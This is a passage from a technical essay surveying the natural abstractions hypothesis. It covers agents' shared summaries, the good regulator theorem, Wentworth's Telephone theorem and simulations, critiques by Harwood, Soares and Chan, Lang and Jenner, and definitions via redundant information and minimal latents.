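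Agents with different goals also have much less reason to choose different summaries when the features they care about are strongly correlated. Suppose one agent cares about feature A, another cares about feature B, and B matches A 90% of the time. The second agent could store A and guess B with 90% accuracy. It would still prefer to store B, but would gain only 10 percentage points of accuracy by doing so.

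Agents with different goals can agree completely on a summary if what they care about is out of view. In the world of a thousand noisy copies of one hidden bit, suppose two agents each have to predict a different unseen cell. Both should store the majority value of the cells they have seen. If they instead had to recall different cells they had already seen, each should store the value of the cell it has to recall, because it would then be right 100% of the time, compared with 90% if it stored the majority value. This somewhat supports Wentworth's emphasis on predicting things far away.

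Agents can also agree because the world offers few ways of getting what they want. In an example adapted from *Natural Abstraction*, a machine grants any wish to an agent that enters the right code. Each day it picks a red code from four possibilities and, independently, a blue code from five. The agent sees both codes but has to enter one of them from memory, and the red keypad fails 1% of the time. An agent with four memory states should store the red code, which works 99% of the time, because with four states it could get the blue code right at most 80% of the time. This is true whatever the agent wishes for, because its goal affects only what it asks for at the end.

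But an agent with five memory states should store the blue code, which always works. In this example, agents with the same amount of memory agree completely, while agents with different amounts may have no information in common. In another of the essay's examples, all agents agree with four signals, disagree with five to thirteen, and agree again at fourteen. That example fits Wentworth's hypothesis better, because even when the agents disagree, they all keep the original four-way division and differ only in how they subdivide it.

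The essay acknowledges that these worlds were designed to produce these results. They prove that agreement is possible, and that it can fail to carry over from small agents to large ones, but they don't show how often either happens in nature.

A weaker kind of agreement, about what most goals favour rather than what every goal favours, is much easier to get. It assumes that an agent is equally likely to want any outcome. Suppose one summary lets an agent bring about n separate versions of everything a second summary lets it bring about, and the versions differ only in which outcomes are swapped. Under some technical conditions, the probability that the first summary is best and the second isn't is then at least n times the probability of the reverse. So agents tend to prefer summaries that keep more options open. The essay describes this as an especially weak and even obvious form of the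 hypothesis. The result doesn't imply that agents will settle on a small set of distinct concepts.

### An agent that doesn't know its goal yet

So far, each agent has known its goal when it chose what to store. An agent that learns its goal later has to prepare for many possible ones, so it has to keep a fuller model.

The idea goes back to cybernetics, the study of control systems. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with (have the same structure as) the system it regulates. Wentworth argues in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that their proof shows much less. Conant and Ashby assume that the regulator sees the system's state perfectly, and prove only that its output depends on that state and nothing else, so a device that only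 repeated its input would count as a model. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, similarly objects that the definition of "internal model" is broad enough to cover systems that don't use one.

Wentworth's repaired version has two rounds of information. The regulator first sees some data X about a system S, and stores a summary M. Later it sees Y, which determines what game it is playing, and it chooses an action using M and Y. He makes four assumptions:

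- The regulator makes the best possible decisions on average.
- Information arrives in two rounds, so the regulator has to remember something.
- It stores as little information as it can without making worse decisions.
- The games are varied enough that, whenever two data sets lead to different beliefs about S, at least one game calls for different actions.

It follows that M carries the same information as the Bayesian posterior P(S|X), the probabilities that a perfect reasoner would give to the states of S after seeing X. If two data sets lead to the same posterior, the same action is best in every game, so a regulator that stores as little as possible won't distinguish them. It has to distinguish data sets with different posteriors, because the best action differs in at least one game.

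In the two-bit world, an agent that must decide what to store before it learns whether it has to guess A or B should store both. Two agents with different goals would store different bits if each knew its goal in advance, but they need to store the same two bits if either could be asked for A or B.

However, the agent must have room for the full posterior. In the world of copies, that means storing the exact count and not just the majority value. The difference between a count of 900 and 901 would matter only for a bet at odds of about 9⁸⁰¹ to 1, which no real agent will ever face. Wentworth's theorem doesn't cover agents that accept slightly worse decisions, and these include every agent the natural abstractions hypothesis is about.

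*Natural Abstraction* also corrects Wentworth on where in an agent the posterior is. Suppose one agent's sensor is right 90% of the time and another's is right 70% of the time. Each needs to store only its sensor's last reading, so their memories look the same. But they accept different bets, because the 90% and 70% figures are built into their policies. An agent as a whole has to contain the posterior, but its memory alone may not. Two agents could also divide the same posterior into different concepts, since the theorem fixes M only up to a relabelling.

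### World models in general agents

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) reaches a related conclusion without assuming perfect decisions or minimal memory. It assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, and that the agent can see the current state and get from any state to any other. The agent accepts goals of up to n steps. For each goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

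They prove that you can then work out the environment's rules by watching what the agent chooses. If an action leads from one state to another with probability p, your estimate of p will be wrong by at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The method offers the agent a series of choices. Suppose a lever opens a door 30% of the time. You ask the agent to pull it 100 times and let it choose between two targets, at most k openings or more than k. A competent agent will choose "more than k" when k is 20 and "at most k" when k is 40. It will switch at a value of k close to 30, and dividing that value by 100 gives an estimate of the probability. With a failure rate of 10%, the estimate's error is at most about 0.07 for goals of about 100 steps and 0.007 for goals of about 10,000 steps.

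This conclusion doesn't apply to an agent that pursues only one-step goals. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely, so we can't infer the probabilities from its choices. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to settings with incomplete observation and randomness.

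This is probably the best theoretical reason to expect capable agents to know the same things about their shared environment, but they may not have the same concepts. Richens and colleagues show that the agent's policy encodes the rules, but two systems can behave identically while working quite differently inside, as Wentworth told Filan. The theorem also assumes a given set of states, so it doesn't show how an agent would divide up the world for itself.

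According to the theorem, an agent that is good at every goal up to a certain length must know every transition probability in the environment. If the states are positions of atoms, an agent smaller than its world can't store all of those probabilities. It must therefore be bad at many goals, and what it knows will depend on which goals it is good at.

### When the tasks don't fit

Turner, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Trade-Offs Between Tasks Induced by Capacity Constraints Bound the Scope of Intelligence*, study an agent that has several tasks and too little memory for them. Their simplest example is an agent in a corridor with two rewards. If both rewards are to its right, it can collect them by always moving right, which requires no information about where it is. If there is one on each side, it needs one bit to know when to turn round, and with less than that it has to give up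 a reward.

They then simulated an agent in the middle of a three-by-three grid, with a goal that could appear in either of two places. They used rate-distortion theory to find the policy closest to the ideal one for each amount of memory. When one goal was closer or appeared more often, agents with little memory specialised in it. When the two goals were equally attractive, the agents hedged, for example by heading for each with probability one half.

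The two-bit world has the same pattern. Suppose an agent has to guess A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and doesn't know beforehand which it will be. If it can store only one bit, storing A makes it right 85% of the time, compared with 65% for storing B. If the percentages were reversed, it should store B. If the tasks are equally common, storing A, storing B, and storing whether both are 1 all work equally well, as they did for the agent with two coin flips and one switch. So having many goals leads agents to the same summary only if they have enough memory. With less memory, two agents with the same list of goals can store different things because they weight the goals differently.

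How severe the conflict is depends on the tasks. Turner and colleagues found that an agent with goals at opposite edges of the grid did almost perfectly with one bit but much worse with less than that. At low capacity, it did worse than an agent with goals in adjacent corners. The adjacent-corner task takes more information to solve perfectly, but its two halves have more in common.

### Prediction as a substitute for goals

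If different goals lead agents to different summaries, perhaps agents could choose summaries by how well the summaries predict. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, 2026) identifies a problem with one version of this idea. The paper considers agents that choose between several candidate abstractions while acting. It works within active inference, a theory in which a single objective drives both an agent's actions and its learning about the world.

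One kind of agent scores each abstraction by how well it can predict the labels that abstraction assigns. Suppose the agent gives edible and poisonous mushrooms the same label. It can then confidently and correctly predict that the next thing it finds in the wood will be a "mushroom". An abstraction that separated the two kinds would lead to more mistakes, because the agent would also have to predict which kind it will find. The coarser abstraction can therefore score higher even though it merges things that call for different actions, and collecting more of its labels will never reveal the problem.

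Kandemir and Çelikok prove that such an agent can keep losing reward at a constant rate forever, however it explores. If one of the candidates is correct and rewards depend only on its labels, an agent that scores the same candidates by how well they predict future reward has an average loss per step that shrinks towards zero. The paper dates from October 2026, and its authors disclose that AI agents found the counterexamples behind its negative results, so it deserves some independent checking.

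The problem arises when the test for each abstraction depends on the abstraction itself. The information bottleneck avoids this by fixing the prediction target in advance, as does Wentworth's approach of asking what a summary reveals about distant parts of the world. But someone still has to choose the target. Future reward can be used to compare all the abstractions one agent might adopt, but two agents with different goals would have different rewards to predict.

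### Do abstractions depend on the observer?

Alfred Harwood argues in *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) that when minds share concepts, it is almost entirely because the minds are similar. He mentions an earlier essay, *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, that covers much of the same material.

His first examples concern senses and resources. A system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept "blue", even if an otherwise identical system with a colour camera does. A program with unlimited memory can use a lookup table with an entry for every situation, so it doesn't need concepts.

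Harwood's main example varies only the goal. Two systems play a game on a six-by-six grid of black and white pixels, which they can flip one at a time. One scores points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half. The other scores points for white pixels around the rim and black pixels in the inner four-by-four square. Both have to use short programs. Harwood expects the first system to form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second to form "rim" and "middle".

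These are as different as A and B in the two-bit world. Half of the 16 inner pixels and half of the 20 rim pixels are in the top half, so knowing whether a pixel is in the top half doesn't help you guess whether it is on the rim.

Harwood concludes that the hypothesis depends on so many conditions (similar senses, environments, constraints and goals) that it comes close to the claim that identical systems form identical concepts. He also suggests that objectively good abstractions might exist even if most agents don't use them. General relativity may be the correct account of gravity, but an agent with no interest in gravity won't learn it.

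One commenter agreed that the environments have to be similar but rejected the other conditions, arguing that people can't see infrared or radio waves, yet found concepts for both once they became capable enough. On this view, narrow agents use different subsets of one discrete set of abstractions, and agents with general-purpose abilities can use nearly all of it. An agent could reason without these abstractions, but it might need exponentially more computing power or data. Another commenter pointed out that deaf-blind people, such as Helen Keller, learn to use the same concepts as everyone else.

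The first commenter also accepted that it would count against the hypothesis if highly capable agents with different goals or constraints failed to converge, or if agents used a continuous range of concepts. This test is more definite than "a wide variety of cognitive architectures", though a defender could still dismiss any counterexample by saying the agent was not capable enough.

A third commenter changed the pixel game by putting both systems on the same board, so that each would need the other's concepts to predict what the other would do. Similarly, predicting honeybees would require their concepts, because their dances tell other bees where to find nectar. People have learned to read the dances, but Harwood anticipates this point and says that it took years of study by people who wanted to understand bees. Their success is evidence that people can learn a bee's concepts, which is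 all that Chan, Lang and Jenner's claim 1c requires, but not that people would acquire those concepts without trying to understand bees.

The pixel game is also an unusually favourable case for Harwood, because its pixels start out random and independent. If each half of the board instead started in a single random colour, either system could remember the whole board in two bits, one for each half. The system with the rim goal would then have a use for the concept "top half", although its goal doesn't mention it. It would still need "rim" to know which pixels to turn white. Agents in a world with this kind of structure might therefore share the concepts they use to describe the world but differ in those they use to describe their goals.

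Another commenter quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who makes a similar distinction. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI system, but he expects concepts that involve the system itself to differ much more from ours. For example, the system might have nothing like our notion of "easy to understand".

Harwood also reports a suggestion by another researcher, Alex Altair, for making the dispute more precise. Perhaps small changes in an agent's goals change its abstractions only slightly, and only enormous changes produce very different ones. This is false in the two-bit world when A and B matter almost equally, because a tiny change in their importance can switch which one the agent stores. It could still be true of worlds with more structure, but Harwood knew of no work that had tried to measure it.

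Other critics argue that even physics doesn't provide concepts independent of the observer. To derive the laws of heat from the motion of particles, physicists have to decide which arrangements of particles to treat as the same, and different observers could decide differently. Physicists also get their data from instruments that work at particular scales. Wentworth answers that a gas's chaotic motion soon erases nearly all information about its past except a few quantities such as its energy, so no observer could use the rest for long. But an observer that could follow individual molecules for a billionth of a second would find quite different variables useful during that time.

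## Why would the information that matters far away be small?

Wentworth argues that influence travels through many small steps, and random disturbances at these steps destroy nearly all the detail. Distant things can then depend only on the information that every step preserves. This is a good reason to expect most information about a system to disappear with distance, but it doesn't prove that what remains is small.

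### Noise, chaos and distance

In *The Telephone Theorem*, Wentworth compares the physical world to the party game telephone, in which people whisper a message down a line. Physics is local, so each thing directly affects only its immediate surroundings. If you measure a toaster's temperature from across the kitchen, the heat has to pass through many layers of air, and small currents in each layer blur the signal. You can correct for predictable changes, such as the air always being cooler than the toaster by a known amount, but unpredictable changes add up. After enough layers, the only information left is what nearly every layer has passed on nearly perfectly.

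Many systems also amplify noise. A system is *chaotic* if tiny differences in its state grow until they change its large-scale behaviour. Suppose each collision between gas molecules multiplies a small error in a molecule's position by 100. An error of a trillionth of a molecule's width then grows to a full width in six collisions, which take about a billionth of a second in ordinary air. From then on, you can't predict which molecules will collide. But collisions don't change the total energy, the number of molecules or the volume of the box, so these quantities still help you predict the gas's behaviour much later.

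Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who became one of Wentworth's critics, finds this part of the argument attractive. You could correctly predict one particular molecule's velocity after a long time if you knew the starting state precisely enough and could simulate every collision. With much less than that, the best you can do is a standard probability distribution that depends only on the average energy per molecule. Soares expects that even a far more intelligent agent would have to use the same distribution, because there is nothing useful to learn between the average and the full simulation. He and Wentworth both hoped that concepts like "tree" and "window" would be somewhat like energy.

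Soares uses dice to show how a total can become the only thing that matters. If two dice add up to 5, the first is equally likely to show 1, 2, 3 or 4, and can't show 5 or 6. If 2,000 dice add up to 5,000, the average is still 2.5, but any single die can show any number from 1 to 6. The probabilities fall smoothly from about 35% for a 1 to about 5% for a 6, and you can work them out from the average alone.

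The argument depends on noise or on the agent's limits. If a gas were perfectly isolated and obeyed classical mechanics exactly, it would never lose information in the information-theoretic sense, because you could run the equations backwards from its later state to find its earlier one. Wentworth points out that real gases have quantum uncertainty, which chaos quickly amplifies. Even without that uncertainty, an agent smaller than its world couldn't recover the earlier state, because it can't measure or simulate every molecule.

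### A simulated world of 50,000 variables

Wentworth tested the idea in 2021, in *Computing Natural Abstractions*. Calculating exactly what information one part of a complicated system contains about another is generally intractable, so he chose a model simple enough for standard matrix calculations. Its 50,000 variables were points on a plane, joined to nearby points in a mesh of triangles, so most pairs were many steps apart, as in physical space. Each variable was a weighted sum of a few neighbours plus independent, normally distributed noise. You can picture a solid object whose parts push on each other while heat jostles them.

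He picked two distant neighbourhoods, one with 109 variables and one with 129, and asked how many numbers it would take to summarise everything in one that was relevant to the other. To find out, he calculated their *covariance matrix*, a table of how strongly each variable in one neighbourhood varies with each variable in the other. If a single quantity, such as temperature, accounted for all the connections, every row would be a multiple of the same row. With two such quantities, every row would be a mixture of two basic rows, and so on. The table's *singular values* measure the strength of these independent patterns, so the summary needs as many numbers as there are nonzero singular values.

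The five largest singular values are listed below for the original pair of neighbourhoods and for a second pair, in which a third neighbourhood replaced the second.

| Pattern | Neighbourhoods 1 and 2 | Neighbourhoods 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 599,000 | 750 billion |
| 2 | 122 | 58.8 billion |
| 3 | 0.19 | 251 million |
| 4 | 0.0010 | 2,240 |
| 5 | 0.00020 | 14.6 |

Wentworth doesn't trust values smaller than about a hundred-millionth of the largest, because they could be rounding errors. By that standard, each pair needs a summary of about three variables. His upper limits are seven variables for the first pair and eight for the second.

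The summaries were also similar. Two of the patterns in neighbourhood 1 that mattered to neighbourhood 2 were almost identical to two that mattered to neighbourhood 3, with correlations of about 0.996. This matches the hypothesis's prediction that observers in different places need roughly the same summary. Other runs gave similar results, with summaries of two to five variables, unless the neighbourhoods were very close together or overlapped.

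When Wentworth gradually enlarged a neighbourhood, the number of variables on its edge grew, but the summary stayed the same size. So the summary was not just a list of the edge variables, even though all influence has to pass through them. He also tried networks with completely random links, where even the most distant variables were only a few steps apart. Those summaries needed ten or twelve variables, and summaries for different observers matched less reliably.

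When the links were weak, noise erased everything, and when they were strong, a single pattern dominated the whole network. Wentworth set them at the boundary between these two cases, reasoning that a system that abstracts well there should do so everywhere.

These results are encouraging for one kind of world, but the count of three variables depends on what the computer's arithmetic could detect, so fainter patterns may exist below the cutoff. Covariance also depends on how widely the variables range, so a pattern with a small singular value could still carry a fair amount of information. The slides for a talk on this work, Topos Institute's *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, include the same leading values for the first pair. Their general claim is only that we can *pick* chunks of the world so that their summaries are low-dimensional. This doesn't establish how many other ways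 of choosing chunks would fail.

### Why he dropped the linear models

Wentworth planned to handle more realistic systems by treating each small region as approximately linear. He gave this up within six months, and explained why in a September 2021 update to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. He had come to think that chaos determines which information survives, and you can't tell whether a system is chaotic by looking at a small region of its possible states.

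A linear approximation to a small region can miss the fact that a rule loses information. Suppose one rule multiplies a number by ten at each step, so 0.4719 becomes 4.719, then 47.19. Small differences grow tenfold at each step, but dividing always recovers the starting number. A second rule also drops the whole-number part after each multiplication, so 0.4719 becomes 0.719, then 0.19. Small differences still grow tenfold, but each step permanently erases a digit of the starting number. The two rules look identical if we examine only small differences between nearby numbers, because the linear approximation leaves out how the second rule keeps bringing numbers back to the range between 0 and 1.

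Wentworth had no efficient way to simulate chaotic systems, so he went back to theory. Physicists already summarise these systems with conserved quantities and a particular family of probability distributions, and he tried to generalise both.

### The Telephone theorem

A *Markov chain* X₀ → X₁ → X₂ → … is a sequence in which each variable depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. In Wentworth's physical picture, X₀ is the system of interest and the later variables are layers around it, each enclosing the one before. Anything that gets from the system to a distant layer must pass through all the layers between. The variables can also describe one system, such as a gas, at successive moments.

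The Telephone theorem is about what a distant layer reveals about the system. If X₁ contains a finite amount of information about X₀, then there are functions f₁, f₂, … for which:

- P(X₀ | Xₜ) = P(X₀ | fₜ(Xₜ)), so fₜ(Xₜ) keeps everything that layer t reveals about the system.
- fₜ(Xₜ) settles down as t increases, in the sense that the probability of any noticeable further change shrinks to zero.

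The functions can be the forecasts P(X₀ | Xₜ), the probabilities that someone who saw only layer t would give to each possible state of the system.

The proof starts from the fact that passing a message on can't add information about the original. So the mutual information I(X₀;Xₜ) never rises from one layer to the next. It also can't fall below zero, so it must approach some limit. Far enough along the chain, the difference between any layer t and any later layer t + k is therefore less than any small number ε you choose:

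I(X₀;Xₜ) − I(X₀;Xₜ₊ₖ) < ε.

Once you have seen layer t, the later layer has nothing to add about X₀. The difference is therefore exactly what layer t would tell someone who had already seen the later one, or I(X₀;Xₜ | Xₜ₊ₖ). Since this is nearly zero, seeing both layers leads to almost the same forecast as seeing only the later one:

P(X₀ | Xₜ, Xₜ₊ₖ) ≈ P(X₀ | Xₜ₊ₖ).

But seeing both also gives the same forecast as seeing only layer t, because the later layer adds nothing. So P(X₀ | Xₜ) ≈ P(X₀ | Xₜ₊ₖ), and the forecasts have stopped changing.

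In *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise*, Leon Lang proves an exact version of the theorem for a single step, when each variable has finitely many possible values. The step loses no information about X₀ if and only if the variables before and after it give the same forecast of X₀, for every pair of values that can occur together. Wentworth calls this kind of agreement a *deterministic constraint*. It means you can calculate the same quantity from either of two neighbouring layers, like the energy of an isolated gas now and a moment later.

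For example, suppose the system consists of two independent fair bits, A and B. Each layer copies A perfectly but flips B with a probability of 10%. After t layers, B's copy is correct with probability (1 + 0.8ᵗ)/2.

| Steps | B's copy is correct | Information about A | Information about B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 bit | 0.531 bits |
| 2 | 82% | 1 bit | 0.320 bits |
| 5 | 66% | 1 bit | 0.079 bits |
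| 10 | 55% | 1 bit | 0.008 bits |
| 20 | 51% | 1 bit | 0.0001 bits |

The total falls from 2 bits in the system itself towards a limit of 1 bit. The forecast for A is always certain, while the forecast for B approaches 50:50. A distant observer therefore needs to remember only the copy of A.

### Averages that carry information

Information can also survive without any exact constraint. In another of Wentworth's examples, you cut two new pieces of string to match an old one, throw the old one away, and repeat with each new piece. Suppose every cut has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre. After ten rounds you have 1,024 strings, and a typical one differs from the original by about 3.2 millimetres. But their average length differs from the original's by only about 1 millimetre, however many more rounds you do. Each round has more cuts than the last, so its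 errors cancel out more in the average.

The averages of successive rounds are never exactly equal, but the gap between them shrinks towards zero, which is enough for the theorem. If the original lengths varied by about 10 millimetres, the strings would carry 3.83 bits of information about the original after one round and 3.33 bits in the limit.

Chan, Lang and Jenner think readers could easily miss this. In the 2021 update, Wentworth summarised the theorem as showing that all information is "either perfectly conserved or completely lost in the long run". The strings lose some information about the original length in the early rounds and then keep nearly all the rest, even though no exact constraint ever holds between consecutive rounds. Wentworth had described this loophole himself when he introduced the theorem. He suspects that some kind of average is responsible whenever a constraint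 becomes exact only in the limit.

### The hope for a simple formula

Even if a distant part of the world depends on only a few summary numbers, describing how it depends on them could take an enormous table. For 100 patches of wood with two possible states each, the table would need about 10³⁰ probabilities for each value of the summary. Brains and computers must use something more compact, and Wentworth hoped that an old theorem in statistics would show what it was.

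Koopman (1936), in *On distributions admitting a sufficient statistic*, is one source of the theorem, which also bears the names of Pitman and Darmois. It is the classical result behind Millidge's point about summaries of a fixed size. Suppose you take many independent samples X₁, …, Xₙ from one distribution to estimate its parameters Θ. Under some smoothness conditions, a sufficient statistic whose size doesn't grow with n exists only if the distribution has the *exponential family* form:

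P(X | Θ) = (1/Z(Θ)) · exp( f(Θ) · Σ g(Xᵢ) ) · Π h(Xᵢ).

Here g gives the relevant features of each sample, f sets their weights, h is a factor that doesn't depend on the parameters, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The summary is the sum of the features over all the samples. The smoothness conditions rule out the trick of interleaving the samples' digits.

The dice example has this form. When 2,000 dice add up to 5,000, the probability that any given die shows k is close to exp(−0.37k)/Z. The feature is the number on the die, and the weight is −0.37. Physicists use the same kind of formula for a gas, with energy as the feature and a weight that depends on temperature.

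Wentworth's generalisation drops the requirement that the samples are independent and alike. It assumes instead that the variables interact locally, so that their joint distribution is a product of factors ψᵢ, each of which involves only a small group of variables Nᵢ. If a sufficient statistic with D dimensions exists, then

P(X | Θ) = (1/Z(Θ)) · exp( U(Θ) · Σ gᵢ(Nᵢ) ) · h(X) · Π ψⱼ(Nⱼ | Θ).

The sum covers all but a limited set of factors, and the final product covers those exceptions, which can take any form. U and gᵢ have at most D dimensions, and h again doesn't depend on Θ. If each variable has at most k others in its immediate neighbourhood, there are fewer than k²D exceptional variables. With a three-number summary (D = 3) and k = 6, that is fewer than 108, which would be negligible in a system of a million variables.

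Wentworth wanted to apply the theorem to abstraction by replacing the parameters with the state of the world and the sufficient statistic with the information that survives at a distance. The theorem would then imply that nearly all abstractions have the exponential form. An agent could store a few features and weights instead of a huge table. The features would probably be the conserved quantities from the Telephone theorem, as they are in physics. In 2021 he had rough arguments for this and thought he was close to a program that could find a simulation's natural abstractions.

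The link required certain distributions to break into local factors in the way the theorem needs, and it failed because Wentworth's proof that they do was wrong. By 2023 he had told Chan, Lang and Jenner that he thought there was an 80% chance that the whole claim about abstractions was false. The generalised theorem still holds, and Chan, Lang and Jenner wrote out a proof with only some technical conditions left to clarify. But the theorem *assumes* that a small summary exists, so it cannot explain why one should exist. Soares complained that its interesting conclusions follow rather shallowly from an assumption that is too strong.

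### Middle distances

The Telephone theorem describes what happens as distance goes to infinity, and Chan, Lang and Jenner object that useful abstractions are lost before that limit. A gear's rotation matters to someone a few feet away, but in another galaxy, noise has erased it as thoroughly as the motion of the gear's atoms. Both are therefore lost in the theorem's infinite limit, even though the rotation is a useful abstraction nearby.

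A problem appears if we add a third bit, C, to the example above, and each step flips it with a probability of one in 100,000. After 20 steps, B has practically vanished, but 0.997 bits of information about C remain. After a million steps, C has practically vanished too. An observer 20 steps away should remember both A and C, but the theorem's limit contains only A.

A theory of the stretches in between would help. From step 20 to step 100, the total information about the three bits falls only from about 1.997 bits to 1.989. Chan, Lang and Jenner suggest looking for plateaus like this, where information nearly stops disappearing for a while. The plateau is clear in this example because B and C fade at such different rates. If a system had thousands of details that faded at many rates in between, the information would decline steadily, with no obvious place to separate an abstraction from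 the details beneath it. Chan, Lang and Jenner regard it as an open question whether the real world has distinct levels or a smooth transition.

Soares made a harsher version of the objection. He questioned Wentworth about a related theorem and found that it required infinitely many variables. When he tried to approach the infinite case through finite ones, the information in the limit wasn't the limit of the information in the finite cases. He wanted a theory that could explain concepts like "window", and the world contains only finitely many windows. He thought the Telephone theorem had the same weakness.

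The proof of the Telephone theorem does imply something about finite chains. If a chain starts with 3 bits of information about the system, at most 300 of its steps can lose more than 0.01 bits each, because the total loss can't exceed 3 bits. On all the other steps, the forecast hardly changes. But this is a weak result, because a loss of 0.001 bits per step adds up to a whole bit over 1,000 steps, and you can't tell from the argument which details will survive as far as you need them to.

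Wentworth accepted the criticism and agreed that finite approximations were the right goal. He said he had been working on them, but that they were harder than he had expected when he wrote most of his essays on the subject.

### How much survives?

The Telephone theorem does not limit how much information survives. If every layer copied a million independent bits perfectly, the forecasts would stop changing immediately, and a distant observer would need all million bits to keep everything the layer revealed. Wentworth had nevertheless cited the theorem as showing that distant parts of a large system interact only through a relatively low-dimensional summary. Chan, Lang and Jenner called this claim false.

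Light is a physical example of the problem. It crosses empty space with little disturbance, so a telescope can record millions of details of a galaxy from millions of light years away. When a reader raised the case of starlight, Wentworth replied that the light still passes through many layers, each of which happens to preserve its information almost perfectly. Starlight is therefore consistent with the theorem, but it shows that a lot of information can survive over very long distances. The telescope's picture is tiny compared with a description of every atom in the galaxy, so it technically satisfies the abstractability claim, but it holds far more information than the three numbers that describe a gas.

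Another reader noted that every pixel of his visual field carries information from a distance, while his model of the world contains far less information than those pixels do. Noise may explain why we can't see a cat's individual atoms from across the room, but it doesn't explain why we summarise the thousands of details we can see as "cat". That further reduction must have another cause, such as limited memory or the agent's goals.

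Wentworth conceded this point as well. He said he had taken "deterministic constraints" to imply "low-dimensional" because the two usually go together in physics, but that in hindsight the implication was arguably not true in general. Low dimensionality is therefore an empirical claim about our universe, as he had said in 2021, and the evidence for it comes from familiar examples and simulations like his.

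Lang had a more basic complaint. In a comment on *The Telephone Theorem* that he labelled an uncharitable summary, he called the mathematics "pretty tautological". The forecast P(X₀ | Xₜ) by definition keeps everything that Xₜ reveals about X₀, and the rest of the theorem amounts to the fact that you can't keep losing information forever. He thought Wentworth really wanted to replace the forecasts with recognisable quantities like temperature, pressure or volume, and he saw no method for finding these in a general system. Lang seems right about the theorem's content, though the theorem still points to something worth looking for. Wentworth was excited partly because searching for a conserved quantity means solving equations, which is hard but much easier than averaging over every possible pattern of noise.

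The theorem also covers only one sequence of layers at a time. A closed oven leaks heat through its walls but lets light out only through the glass door, so observers on different sides could receive different information about the food. Wentworth listed this among his open questions in 2021, noting that a great many sequences of layers are possible, each with its own surviving features. His simulation suggested that these features would be largely the same across sequences, but no theorem guaranteed it.

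Soares doubted that they would agree closely enough. He guessed that a definition of natural abstraction loose enough to include windows would also include a great many other abstractions, and that which ones a mind uses would depend heavily on its architecture, training and goals. Wentworth kept the theorem as his main foundation for about a year and a half, until he proposed a different one in *The Lightcone Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2023).

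## Do the shared summaries depend on how the world is divided into variables?

The shared summaries depend on the choice of variables under both definitions that Wentworth proposed in 2022 to replace distance. Each definition starts with a list of variables, and two correct lists for the same system can give different summaries. Wentworth thinks physics supplies the right list, but nobody has shown how to derive it.

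He looked beyond distance because the Telephone theorem gives a separate summary for each sequence of layers around a system, and he wanted one summary that would work for all of them.

### Redrawing one variable at a time

Wentworth's essay *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (2022) starts from the idea that you can learn a good abstraction in many places and use it in many others. For example, you can learn from almost any pencil that pencils are made of wood with a graphite core, and apply this to the next one you see.

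To make the idea precise, suppose you have variables X₁, …, Xₙ and know their joint distribution. Pick one variable at random, throw away its value, and draw a new value from its distribution given the current values of all the others. Then repeat this many times. The *redundant information* is whatever the final values still reveal about the original ones:

redundant information = I(X⁰; X^∞)

X⁰ is the full list of values at the start, and X^∞ is the list after arbitrarily many redraws. Statisticians call this procedure Gibbs sampling and use it to draw samples from complicated distributions. They want the values to stop depending on the starting list quickly, whereas Wentworth is interested in what information about the starting list remains.

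His simplest example is a coin flip and a written record of the result. If you throw away either one and redraw it given the other, it comes out the same as before, so the result is never lost. But if the record is wrong 10% of the time, each redraw has a 10% chance of introducing an error, and after 20 redraws less than a thousandth of a bit of information about the original result is left.

More generally, a finite system eventually loses all information about its starting values if every combination of values is possible, however unlikely. This can take a very long time, though. Suppose you measure a stick 10,000 times, with an independent error of about 1 millimetre each time. In each round, you redraw the stick's length from the measurements and then redraw all the measurements from the new length. A round typically shifts the length by about 0.014 millimetres, so it drifts by only about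 0.14 millimetres in 100 rounds. After a million rounds it has drifted by about 14 millimetres, and you can no longer tell the original length to the nearest millimetre.

Wentworth dealt with this by considering infinitely many variables. The answer then depends on whether the number of variables or the number of redraws grows faster, and he left that problem for a mathematician to solve. In a comment on the essay, Leon Lang added that a system with infinitely many variables might often preserve an infinite amount of information, in which case the summary would not be small.

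If the definition can be made to work, it should cover every sequence of layers at once. Suppose you can work out some fact about a system from any one of many successive layers. Redrawing a variable changes at most one layer. The other layers still contain the fact, so the new value has to agree with it. The fact therefore survives the redraws, whichever layers you choose. Wentworth concluded that distant parts of a system are independent once you know everything that survives.

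This would fill a gap in the Telephone theorem, but Wentworth only sketched the proof and expected it to contain subtle errors. Chan, Lang and Jenner weren't sure the result could be proved. Like the Telephone theorem, it doesn't establish how large the summary is. Wentworth acknowledged this even while calling his abstractability claim "basically proven".

He later told Chan, Lang and Jenner about a version that measures redundancy about a chosen target and doesn't need infinitely many variables. You remove variables one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal loses the most information about the target. If the target has 1 bit of entropy and there are 1,000 variables, the losses can't add up to more than 1 bit, so at least one step must lose 0.001 bits or less. At that step, you could drop any one of the remaining variables and lose almost nothing. Any information they contain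 about the target is therefore redundant, although they might contain none.

### The smallest latent that explains everything

At the end of 2022, Wentworth proposed another definition, which starts with the agent rather than the world. A Bayesian agent can choose which latents to use in its model. Suppose it has seen many trees and wants a latent that explains what they have in common. Once it knows the general facts about trees, looking at one tree should tell it nothing more about the others. In symbols, the latent Λ should satisfy

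P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ).

A latent that consisted of every fact about every tree would satisfy this condition but be useless as a summary, so Wentworth asked for the smallest latent that satisfies it. A *minimal latent* Λ* satisfies the condition, and every other latent that satisfies it also contains all the information Λ* has about the variables.

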